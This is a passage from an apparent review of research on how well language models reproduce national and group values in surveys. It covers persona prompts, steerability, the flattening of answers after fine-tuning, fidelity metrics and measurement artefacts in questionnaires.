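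The human scores failed the test too. A country can resemble Japan in individualism and differ from it in indulgence, so matching Japan on one or two dimensions doesn't show that anyone's values are Japanese. A model that portrays countries well should reproduce how weakly these dimensions are related, and one that relates them too closely may be relying on stereotypes.

A researcher also cannot solve the problem by picking the most informative dimensions from the human data, because the models' answers have different ones. In the human data, including indulgence brought the groups closer to the full clustering, and including masculinity moved them further from it. In the models' answers, including uncertainty avoidance brought the groups closer, and including long-term orientation moved them further away.

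Grouping countries is also an indirect way to test a claim about a model. A direct test would rank countries by their distance from one model's default answers on half the issues, then check whether the ranking holds on the other half.

### Do the answers fit together?

A model can match a population on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people do not. Suppose half of a population supports only a higher tax on petrol and the other half supports only building more roads. A model that independently answers yes to each proposal half the time gets both percentages right, but it answers yes to both proposals in a quarter of its attempts.

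Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, looked for such failures with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, and people from Germany, the United States, Latin America and the Middle East. They gave Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, a persona prompt for each group and compared its answers with those of OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from the groups, such as replies on a forum where people ask Germans questions. The models answered every question 500 times for each group.

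For eight of the ten groups, OpinionGPT came closer than the persona prompts to the human answers on single questions. Persona prompts gave too narrow a range of answers, sometimes only a single option, while OpinionGPT often showed more disagreement within a group than really exists.

To see how answers fit together, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each of the 175 questions with ordered options. For every pair of questions, they calculated how strongly the averages correlate, or rise and fall together, across the ten groups. They then checked whether the same pairs of questions correlate in the human data and whether the correlations are equally strong.

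| | Match in pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error in the correlations (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages in shuffled order | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Persona prompts matched the pattern of the human correlations slightly better than OpinionGPT did and their size slightly worse, but both methods were far from the human data. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, the persona prompts' match in pattern rose to 0.240 and OpinionGPT's fell to about zero (−0.018). They suggest that separately trained versions may come to differ in arbitrary ways, whereas a prompted model produces all ten portrayals from the same parameters.

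The study could not check combinations of answers, such as the one about petrol tax and roads. The models answered each question separately, so no simulated person answered two questions, and the correlations were computed only from the averages of ten groups. Two opinions can go together across regions without going together among the people of any one region. Phi-3 is also a small model from 2024, and larger ones may do better. Sampling error in the survey can't account for the gap, though, because the two halves of the human sample matched almost perfectly.

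### When the average is right and every group is wrong

Even on a single question, a model can match a country's average and still misrepresent its people. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model does this by swapping two groups' answers, but there are other ways it can happen. Suppose half of a population lives in cities, where 80% want shops to open on Sundays, and half lives in villages, where 40% do, so overall support is 60%. Three imaginary models answer for each group.

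| | Cities | Villages | Everyone | Average error per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 80% | 40% | 60% | |
| Model that ignores the groups | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model that exaggerates | 100% | 20% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model that swaps the groups | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40 points |

A study that only compared national figures would give all three models a perfect score.

Da Silva and colleagues designed their Population Fidelity framework to separate these errors. Let sᵢ be the survey's response distribution for group i, mᵢ the model's, and d the normalised earth mover's distance. Then

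accuracy = 1 − the average of d(sᵢ, mᵢ) over all groups

A = the median of d(mᵢ, mⱼ) ÷ the median of d(sᵢ, sⱼ), over all pairs of groups

adaptability = the smaller of A and 1/A

structure = ρ, or 0 if ρ is negative

where ρ is the rank correlation between the model's list of distances between groups and the survey's list. Adaptability is high if the groups differ by the right amount, and structure is high if the right pairs of groups are far apart. The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so a model with a score near zero on one of them cannot make up for it with the others.

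In the example, the model that ignores the groups has an adaptability of 0, and the one that exaggerates has 0.5. The model that swaps the groups has a perfect 1, because its groups are the right distance apart. Structure is meant to detect such swaps, but it requires at least three groups.

Even then, it misses some of them, because the distance between two groups doesn't show which has the higher share of yes answers. Suppose 20% of villagers, 50% of people in towns and 80% of people in cities say yes. A model that swaps towns and cities gets a structure score of 0, which makes its overall score 0. A model that swaps villages and cities, the two most opposed groups, keeps every distance the same. Its structure and adaptability scores are both 1 and its accuracy is 0.6, so its overall score is 0.84. An exact reversal is unlikely with hundreds of groups, but the overall score is reliable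 only when read alongside accuracy.

### Machine bias

Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the analysis in a study by Boelaert and colleagues (2025) and built on it. The study used four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political position, attendance at religious services and trust in people. Boelaert and colleagues divided respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The prompts imitated an interview in which the respondent had already given these details.

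The models' answers varied far less between groups than people's did. For Mixtral, a French model, the median distance between two groups' answers about happiness was 0.033, compared with 0.115 in the survey, a ratio A of 0.29. A model's error for a group depended mostly on how far the group was from the model's average answer. This distance mattered more than the groups' social traits in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

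Boelaert and colleagues call this pattern machine bias, to distinguish it from a bias towards a particular part of society. If a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, the groups it represents best are those that happen to hold that view. They might be retired Germans on a question about happiness and a different group on a question about trust. So a good match with a group on one question does not reliably predict a good match on the next. Studies that average over many questions, as Santurkar and colleagues did, are less affected by such chance matches.

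When da Silva and colleagues applied their own measures to these models and newer ones, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. Structure was the weakest of the three scores in 159 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method of collecting the answers. It was usually weak even when models exaggerated the differences between groups. Of nine such cases in models without cultural fine-tuning, only one had a ρ above 0.1.

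An accuracy of 0.83 is lower than that of a rule that gives every group the overall average, which scores between 0.85 and 0.92 depending on the question. The rule did at least as well as the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. Most models would have been more accurate if they had known the overall average and used it for every group, ignoring the prompt's details about the respondent.

The structure scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because some groups contain only about 20 respondents. Two random samples of 20 from a population evenly split on trust would differ by about 13 percentage points on average, so part of the pattern in the survey is due to chance, and a second survey would not score 1 either.

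There are signs of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 Terra, which had a higher overall score on three of the four questions but a slightly lower one on political position. Its overall score of 0.73 on religious attendance implies a structure score of at least 0.38, since the other two scores cannot exceed 1.

*Synthetic social data* (2025) compared how closely six models and small, unrepresentative samples of people matched the World Values Survey. The human samples usually matched it better, including some demographic subgroups of 3 to 42 people. A researcher who can afford only a few dozen interviews might therefore learn more from them than from any number of simulated ones.

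### How much does a person's country reveal?

A model close to Sweden's average may still be far from many Swedes. Wightman and colleagues scored how closely each of ten models aligned with each of about 50,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. They then tried to predict these scores from each person's country, from 15 social traits such as education, income, occupation and religion, and from both together.

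Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as all the traits combined. Averaged across models, the gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst-matched, was 0.090. The widest gap within any one trait was 0.051, between Protestants and Muslims. The gaps between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each national sample to have the same mix of traits, so country was not just standing in for differences in education or income.

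Even so, a person's country is a weak predictor of their alignment score. Suppose one country's average alignment is one standard deviation above that of a typical country, and scores in both follow a bell curve with the same spread. If country explains 28% of the variation in scores, a random resident of the better-matched country scores higher than a random resident of the typical one about 67% of the time. If country explains 7%, the figure is 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

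Adding social traits improved the predictions considerably. Country and traits together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, so each contains information that the other lacks. Allowing the effect of one trait to depend on another, or on the country, hardly improved the predictions for most models. The advantage of the well educated, for example, seems broadly similar across Europe. Well over half of the variation remained unexplained, so no combination of country and traits comes close to identifying the people a model matches.

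The choice of issues also affects how much country matters. For most of the models, country's share fell markedly when Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each describes a fictional person, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person. The full set of questions also covers practical matters such as European integration, climate change and adoption by same-sex couples, on which national politics and media may have more influence. People who share basic values can still disagree about adoption, so a model that matches a population well on basic values may not match it on policy.

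### Training a model to match a country

Developers can try to improve a poor match by fine-tuning a model on survey answers. Da Silva and colleagues used the CultureLLM method, which takes 50 questions from the World Values Survey, rewords them many times and trains the model to give each question a single answer derived from a country's overall results. They trained six models this way on Mexico's results and, separately, on Germany's. They tested the models on the four questions from the machine bias study, none of which was in the training data.

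| Result within the target country | Trained towards Mexico | Trained towards Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in closeness to the country's overall answers | +0.038 | −0.084 |
| Average change in population fidelity score | −0.010 | −0.021 |
| Median adaptability before and after | 0.62 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.50 |

Training towards Mexico brought the models closer to the Mexican average, so a developer who checked only the average would have reported a success. But the models became less accurate about the size of the differences between groups of Mexicans, and their structure scores hardly changed.

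The German result is a failure to extrapolate between issues. The models correctly predicted 88–98% of the text in held-back examples based on the same 50 questions used in training, but on the four new questions their answers moved away from German opinion.

The loss of variety can be much more severe. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions as individual respondents, using details they were given about each person, such as country, age, education and social class. Agreement with the real respondents rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

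The researchers also measured diversity, the average difference between the answers given for people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, and the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7. A model averaging 1.1 gives almost every persona the same answer, whether the persona is Chinese, Nigerian or Australian.

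Part of the explanation is that agreement with individuals rewards the most common answer. But the models did not always pick it. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people answered "trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang, Xu and Zhang see this as a cautious choice that stays close to most people's answers. That cannot fully explain it, because when more than half of the people choose one option, no other fixed answer is closer to people's answers on average.

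Their diversity measure compares individuals from different countries, so the human figure of 37.9 includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as differences between cultures. A model that gave every Nigerian the typical Nigerian answer and every Australian the typical Australian one would score below 37.9, even though it preserved the difference between the two countries. It would still omit minority views within each country. A score of 0.5 allows almost no national differences either.

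### Why groups become flat

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) use "flattening" to mean neglecting differences within a group, such as those between Black and white women. They distinguish it from misportrayal, in which a model's answers reflect how outsiders imagine a group rather than how its members describe themselves. To study both, they collected free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States and from four 2023 models.

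Their evidence of misportrayal varies by group and task. On questions about what it is like to belong to a group, the models' portrayals were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision, and 16 for non-binary people. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive, a task on which the identity in the prompt made little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that text naming a group often comes from people outside it, and that members seldom mention their identity when writing about other subjects.

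They attribute flattening to the way models learn, since training rewards the more likely text. This is only partly right. If 60% of the relevant training examples answer yes and 40% answer no, the standard loss for a model that says yes with probability p is

loss = −0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6. Ideal training on varied answers would therefore preserve the disagreement. If every example gives the same answer, the loss is lowest at p = 1, and the disagreement disappears. CultureLLM's single target answers create exactly this situation. The later stages of ordinary fine-tuning can also concentrate a model's answers, as Santurkar and colleagues found with OpenAI's models.

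This does not explain the collapse in *Aligned but Flattened*, where the training examples were the varied answers of individual respondents. Zhang, Xu and Zhang propose, as an interpretation, that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. In most of their tests, fewer than 10% of the internal units that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards. This overlap alone can't show that the change in units caused the loss of variety. How researchers collect answers could also contribute, since recording only the most probable answer hides any variety in a model's probabilities.

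Training on whole response distributions should help if single target answers are part of the problem. Da Silva and colleagues tried this with one small Qwen model, using national distributions from 46 countries. The model's median fidelity score rose from 0.26 to 0.33, whereas training it towards Mexico with single answers lowered the score to 0.09. On the trust question, measured from the model's probabilities, the two trained versions were almost equally close to the overall average (0.81 and 0.82), but the version trained on distributions had a fidelity score of 0.43 and the other scored 0.

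The comparison somewhat favours the distributions, because the training data included the questions on happiness and trust for four of the five countries. The overall score also improved in only three of eight tests and fell in three others. Training on answers from 22 American groups worked even less well, with a median of 0.17. Learning how those groups differ evidently did not teach the model how groups differ across the five countries.

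Another approach is to train the model on the groups it matches worst. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared three models with 63 demographic groups in three countries. They fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples from its five worst-matched groups. Its misalignment fell by 16.8%, and its match with all five groups improved. But a completely different set of groups then became the worst matched, with elderly Chinese people replacing elderly Americans.

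Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning redistributes the bias. The change in which groups rank last does not prove this by itself, because other groups will take the last places whenever the original five improve enough. To tell whether the model became worse at representing elderly Chinese people, a developer has to compare its answers for them before and after training, and do the same for every other group that was not a target.

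## Steerability: whether a model can be made to answer as a given population would

Fine-tuning takes data and effort, so most people who want a model to answer as Jordanians would prompt it to do so. Steerability is whether this works. It matters most to researchers who doubt that a model has a single set of values. They think a model can reproduce many perspectives because it has learned from texts by many kinds of people, so its default answers reveal little. They consider it more useful to test whether the model can adopt the right perspective when asked.

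### The case for many perspectives

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-3 contained many different biases and that a suitable prompt could select among them. For each participant in large American election surveys, they wrote a short first-person description covering race, gender, age, ideology, party and other details. They checked which candidate GPT-3 was more likely to name after words such as "In 2016, I voted for". GPT-3's more likely candidate matched the participant's reported vote 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020.

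Much of this success may come from simply following the person's party, which the descriptions included. The match was 97% for strong partisans but only 53–62% for people who leaned towards neither party, and random guessing would match about half the time. Another test is harder to pass this way. GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and judges thought a human had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the people's.

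Argyle and colleagues also proposed a way to correct for the unrepresentative mix of people whose writing is online. The researcher takes the descriptions from a representative survey and calculates

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | b) × P(b)

where b is a description, P(b) is its share of the population, and the sum runs over all descriptions. The method corrects the mix of people, but it relies on the model answering correctly for each description. Newer models still have trouble with this. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of simulating survey respondents with GPT-5.4, and the results of both still differed meaningfully from those of human samples.

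In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 value questionnaires after short conversations about unrelated topics such as chess, grammar and poetry. The topic significantly changed the model's scores on all ten personal values and all six of Hofstede's dimensions. A conversation about jokes, for example, led to a higher indulgence score than one about grammar. They concluded that every prompt induces some perspective, so researchers should measure how well they can control a model's perspective rather than treat the model as an individual with fixed values.

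Their measure of control is the average score on the values a prompt asked for minus the average score on the other values, with all scores rescaled from 0 to 1. The best of 16 models reached 0.68 for personal values but only 0.28 for Hofstede's dimensions. None of the four ways of phrasing the prompt was consistently best. The prompts also named the desired values, for instance by describing someone who gives extreme importance to individualism. A model can follow such a description without knowing how individualist Jordanians are.

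AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared four models' answers with survey responses from Egypt and the United States. They used "anthropological prompting" to try to bring the models' answers closer to those of groups that models usually represent poorly. These prompts said that people's origins, language and family ties shape their answers, and that no culture is better than another.

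### Fifteen countries and a demanding yardstick

Khan and colleagues adapted a persona prompt from that study to test steerability for 15 countries. They instructed their five models to imagine being a person from a given country and to convince readers that a typical person from that country had chosen the answer. They also used the program DSPy to search for a better prompt, based on half of the questions and the human answers to them.

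Khan and colleagues turned each country's and each model's answers into a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and measured the straight-line distances between the lists. With the original prompt, the distance between models and people was on average 6.14 times the distance between people of different countries. With the optimised prompt, it was 1.94 times. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. They concluded that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a population than a model told to portray it.

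The comparison may be unfair because each model gave one answer per question, whereas the human figures seem to be national averages, given how little they differ between countries. To see how much this matters, suppose 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% of people chose the four options on every question, as in the earlier example. If the options count as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the national average is 0.567. Khan and colleagues report a standard deviation between countries of 0.114, which puts two countries' averages about 0.16 apart (0.114 × √2).

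| Who answers for the country | Typical distance from its average | Ratio to the distance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| A model that always picks the option nearest the average | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| A randomly chosen resident | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| A model that answers at random | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| A model that always picks the option farthest from the average | 0.57 | 3.5 |

A model that had learned the averages could score 0.6, so comparing single answers with averages does not force the ratio above 1. But the standard is demanding, because another country's average is usually closer to a nation's average than one of its own residents is. A real resident would score about 1.9, roughly the same as the models with the optimised prompt. A ratio of 1.94 therefore reflects how demanding the standard is, and does not show that the answers were unlike a person's.

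The ratio of 6.14 is harder to explain because it exceeds the ratio for the worst possible model in the example. On real questions, a model can be further from a country's answers than in the example if nearly everyone there agrees. Still, a ratio this large suggests that the models did worse than random answers would, or that the scaling or ordering of the answers distorted the distances. It is safer to rely on the result for the optimised prompt.

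Neither ratio shows whether a model's Jordanian answers were closer to Jordan's than to Japan's, which is what someone steering a model most needs to know. Other studies have more hopeful results on this question. C. Wang (2026), cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), simulated respondents to the European Social Survey. Adding a country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results varied substantially between questions. A correlation ignores any error that is the same for every country, so it can show whether a model puts countries in roughly the right order even if all its answers are too secular.

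Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with prompts that each named one of six countries. Seven of the models gave answers closer to those of the country named. Japan and China were difficult to match, even for the two Chinese models.

### Four ways to bring in a country

Researchers often treat "answer as a Jordanian" and "how would a Jordanian answer?" as interchangeable. In July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether they are. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country:

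- Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco
- English for Britain, Kenya and the United States
- Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico
- French for Canada, Hindi for India, Russian for Russia and Chinese for China

One kind of prompt used only the local language. Three others added a sentence in that language: "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" In effect, these sentences ask the model to adapt to a user, portray a resident, or predict a resident's answer, respectively.

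Wedgwood and colleagues used the model's answer in English, with no country mentioned, as a baseline. They measured how far each prompt moved the answer from that baseline, and how much closer it came to the response distribution of people interviewed in the same language and country. For prompts that only changed the language, they compared the answer with the responses of everyone interviewed in that language. Most distances are earth mover's distances. The table shows the reduction in the gap between model and people, followed in brackets by how far the answer moved.

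| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 (0.137) | 0.007 (0.166) | 0.031 (0.193) | 0.073 (0.261) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 (0.105) | 0.018 (0.150) | 0.019 (0.192) | 0.019 (0.209) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 (0.128) | 0.038 (0.168) | 0.059 (0.216) | 0.075 (0.238) |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 (0.128) | −0.007 (0.169) | 0.020 (0.216) | 0.034 (0.255) |

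Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three prompts that mentioned a country worked about equally well. For GPT-5.4, prediction reduced the gap by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. It beat the persona prompt in all 13 combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 11 for Qwen and seven for Claude.

The gap fell by only a fifth, but it could not have fallen to zero, because the model gave a single answer and people disagree. In the example with four options, the best single answer is 0.233 from the population. If the real questions resembled that example, GPT-5.4 would have covered about two-thirds of the distance to the best possible score. Wedgwood and colleagues do not report the true minimum, which depends on how divided people are on the 101 questions.

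Gemini's result also needs some caution because its score covers a different selection of questions. Under the prediction prompt, Gemini gave usable answers to only 79.0% of questions, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4, largely because it refused many questions in Arabic.

The advantage of prediction may be larger than the table shows, because every prompt, including the one that asked for a prediction, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure. But each kind of prompt had only one wording per language, so part of the difference between the persona and prediction prompts could come from the phrasing.

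The gains were largest where people's answers differed most from the models' usual ones. Under the prediction prompt, three of the four models improved most for Jordan. For GPT-5.4, the gap fell by only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen's answers moved further from all three populations. One reason is that the baseline answers already leaned towards these countries, which left less room to improve. In the study by Tao and colleagues, naming Finland also made GPT-4o's answers less like those of Finns. Naming a country in the prompt seems to make a model more likely to change its answer, even when it should not.

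Training for a particular region did not solve the problem. For the three Arabic-speaking countries, predictions by Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved 0.022 further from people's answers on average, while those of the four general models moved 0.036 to 0.121 closer. Airavata, a Hindi model, did about as well as Claude on India. Jais's small size, 8 billion parameters, may partly explain its poor result.

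### Moving an answer and moving it the right way

In every row of the table, the answers moved much further than the gap shrank. Let B be the model's baseline answer, R its answer under the new prompt, H the human distribution and d the distance. Then

reduction in the gap = d(B, H) − d(R, H) ≤ d(R, B)

The reduction cannot exceed the movement, and the two are equal only if every step brings the answer closer to people's answers. The example population shows what can go wrong.

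| Change of answer | Movement | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 to option 3 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| Option 1 to option 4 | 1.000 | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
| Option 2 to option 3 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.067 |
| Option 2 to option 4 | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.433 | −0.133 |

A model that moves from option 2 to option 4 goes in the right direction but overshoots, ending up further from the population than where it started. A researcher who only checked whether the prompt changed the answer, or changed it in the right direction, would count this as a success. Moving from option 2 to option 3 reaches the best available option, but still reduces the gap by much less than the answer moves. The low ratios in Wedgwood and colleagues' results are therefore partly due to disagreement among people. The gap shrank by 28% of the distance moved for GPT-5.4's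 predictions and 9% for Claude's, and some of the shortfall was unavoidable.

With several dimensions, a model can also drift sideways. Asseri and Asseri compared the JEV model's Saudi and American personas on Hofstede's six dimensions. Let h be the published difference between Saudi Arabia and the United States, as a list of six numbers, and m the difference between the model's personas. They calculated

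share covered = (m · h) ÷ |h|²

discrepancy = |m − h| ÷ |h|

In English, the discrepancy between the personas' difference and the published one was 62%, where 0% would be a perfect match and 100% is what a model would get if its two personas gave the same answers. The personas covered 87% of the published difference along its direction, but they also differed at right angles to it by 61% of its size. This sideways difference came mainly from two dimensions. The Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than the American ones on long-term orientation, whereas published scores put Saudis 10 points higher, and the gap in indulgence was almost three times the published one.

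### Language as a cue

Users seldom state their nationality, so it would help if a model could infer the right perspective from the language they write in. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this on three OpenAI models and three sizes of Google's Gemma. They asked each model, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, to imagine surveying random people on a topic. They then used a second model to classify each imagined reply as for or against, and compared the shares in favour with those in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

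Danish and Dutch are good tests of whether a model learns values together with a language, because most speakers of each live in one country. Three of the six models matched Americans better than Danes when answering in Danish, and five matched Americans better than the Dutch when answering in Dutch. All six leaned towards the United States in English, and none did in Portuguese. The highest correlation with any population was about 0.4.

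Better command of a language did not reliably improve the match between a model's answers and the population's. It did for Gemma in all four languages, but for the OpenAI models it did so only in English, and the more capable of them did worse in Dutch. In the published version, Rystrøm and colleagues added the OLMo models from the research institute AI2, and their results were also inconsistent. A model's consistency in answering the same topic predicted its match better than its language skills did, so some of the failure may be noise rather than foreign values. Most countries' answers also correlated with one another at 0.7 or more, so it takes many answers to distinguish a Danish lean from an American one.

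Larger and newer studies have found that language strongly affects what models write, but not in ways that follow local values. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on 14 political topics in 16 languages. They then placed each neutral text on a line between the same model's supporting and opposing texts. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this position, and the model for only 12%. Yet the pattern matched World Values Survey results no better than chance. The effect of a language also differed by topic, so no language was consistently conservative or liberal.

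The systematic part made up only 12% of the total variation, and most of the rest depended on how the request was worded. The researchers also used a single translation of their prompts, so they cannot fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of the wording chosen in it. Asseri and Asseri found signs that such wording matters. Putting the questions in Arabic reduced the share of the Saudi-American difference that JEV covered by about 30 percentage points, while describing the persona in Arabic made little difference. When JEV answered without a persona, switching to Arabic moved its answers in the Saudi direction on only one of the six dimensions.

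Moral judgements show a similar pattern. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements of 13 models with those of speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. This may be partly because the models read Hindi less well, but the best model's reasoning also varied less across languages than its verdicts did. In every language except Hindi, it most often weighed consequences.

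### Knowledge, portrayal and adoption

If a prompt makes a model answer as a population would, the model may know what that population thinks, be able to portray its members, or have adopted their values. Each claim needs different evidence.

Asking a model to predict a population's answers tests what it knows about that population. A model that correctly predicts that most Jordanians consider God very important knows something about Jordan, whatever its own answer would be. A model can be fluent in Arabic and still lack this knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local cultures and found that strong language skills could hide large gaps in what they knew.

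To portray a resident, a model must use what it knows about the population in the resident's voice and stay in character from one question to the next. GPT-5.4's gap was larger with the persona prompt than with the prediction prompt (0.313 compared with 0.270), so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain its weaker portrayals. Claude did equally well with both prompts, so missing knowledge more plausibly explains its errors.

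Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, show that a portrayal can be coherent without referring to any country. They told seven models to be a person who greatly values power, tradition or one of eight other basic values, then gave them psychological questionnaires. The relationships between the values resembled those in people, with a similarity of around 0.8. Most of the links between values and behaviour, such as which charities someone would support, also resembled those in people. They call it "insufficient" to compare a single prompted model with a whole population, so they combined the portrayals. The best mixture weighted each portrayal by the proportion of people with that dominant value, and used the model's answers without a value prompt for the 53% with no dominant value. To portray Japan this way, a researcher would still need to know the Japanese proportions.

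Adoption is a much stronger claim, and none of these experiments supports it. Evidence of adoption would have to come from the model's behaviour after the instruction was gone, for example whether it gave more weight to family duty when it later helped someone plan a career. On the many-perspectives view, even that might only show that the earlier conversation still affected the model, as the conversation about jokes did in the study by Kovač and colleagues. A company can simulate Jordanian customers without adoption, but a government that wants an assistant with the country's values needs it.

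A user who writes "I am from Jordan" has not asked how an average Jordanian would answer, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the model should change its answer. It has good reasons to do so when the question concerns law or etiquette. On religion or politics, it would have to treat nationality as evidence of the user's beliefs, and that evidence is weak because people in the same country disagree so much. The small reductions in the user-country column are therefore not obviously a failure.

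### When the right answer comes from a stereotype

A model can make a good prediction about a population from a crude idea of it. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated in subjects where the contrasts between countries are well known. Under the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's gap fell by 0.187 on religion and science, compared with 0.073 overall. Religiosity was the easiest theme for all four models, while trust in institutions and attitudes to democracy remained difficult. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions, missed the unusually high trust reported in China, and overestimated Argentines' and Colombians' optimism about science.

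The scoring can reward such exaggeration. In the example above, a model that jumps from option 1 to option 4 overshoots the population but still reduces the gap by 0.133. If option 4 is "God is very important", the score improves even though every simulated resident now gives that answer. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested overshot in the same way on Russians' views of sex between unmarried adults.

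Adding details to a persona can introduce further stereotypes. JEV's elderly personas scored 88 points lower on masculinity than its young ones, a larger gap than between its Saudi and American personas on any dimension. Its Saudi women scored 20 points lower on indulgence than its Saudi men, while its American women and men hardly differed. Asseri and Asseri call these contrasts stereotyped, though they had no survey figures for the same groups to show how far each contrast departs from reality. The extra details also weakened the effect of nationality. In English, JEV's personas reproduced 96% of the published Saudi-American difference when the prompt gave only a country, but 85% when it also gave age and gender. Describing respondents more fully to make them realistic may therefore shrink the national difference and add the model's assumptions about age and gender.

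## Whether questionnaires measure a model's culture at all

Even if a model gave steady answers, matched a population on every issue and followed every persona prompt, its answers might still not measure a cultural orientation. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it captures what the researcher says it does. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight every morning is reliable, but it is a poor measure of fitness. Stability is a form of reliability, so a model's answers can pass every test of stability without being valid evidence of a culture.

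The gap between the two can be wide. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with 300 items, and five of the models answered every item with the same number. No respondent could be more consistent. Yet Hofstede's formulas would turn even such answers into a cultural profile. Each dimension adds up differences between pairs of answers, so if every answer is 3,

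individualism = 35 × (3 − 3) + 35 × (3 − 3) + C = C

Khan and colleagues set the constants to zero. With those values, the model scores 0 on all six dimensions, and a researcher could calculate which country is nearest to it.

### When a habit looks like a trait

Most models vary their answers, but a milder form of the same habit can still shape them. Personality questionnaires often contain items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates its absence. Meyer and colleagues write an answer as

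answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + error

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the strength of the trait, and b is a tendency to give high or low numbers whatever the item. For items like the first, k is 1, and for items like the second it is −1.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with no leaning on the trait (θ = 3) and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both items. The model would look anxious on a questionnaire with only items of the first kind, and calm on one with only items of the second kind. With both kinds, a researcher can separate the trait from the bias. Half the difference between the two average answers gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, here 0, and half their sum minus the midpoint gives the bias, here 1.

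Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with one kind of item agreed less with the opposing kind, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than people on most traits. The usual reliability check, whether a respondent's answers to related items agree, was misleading. In the summary by Didenko and colleagues, models looked more consistent when there were fewer opposing items, with a correlation of −0.95 across 29 questionnaires and tasks.

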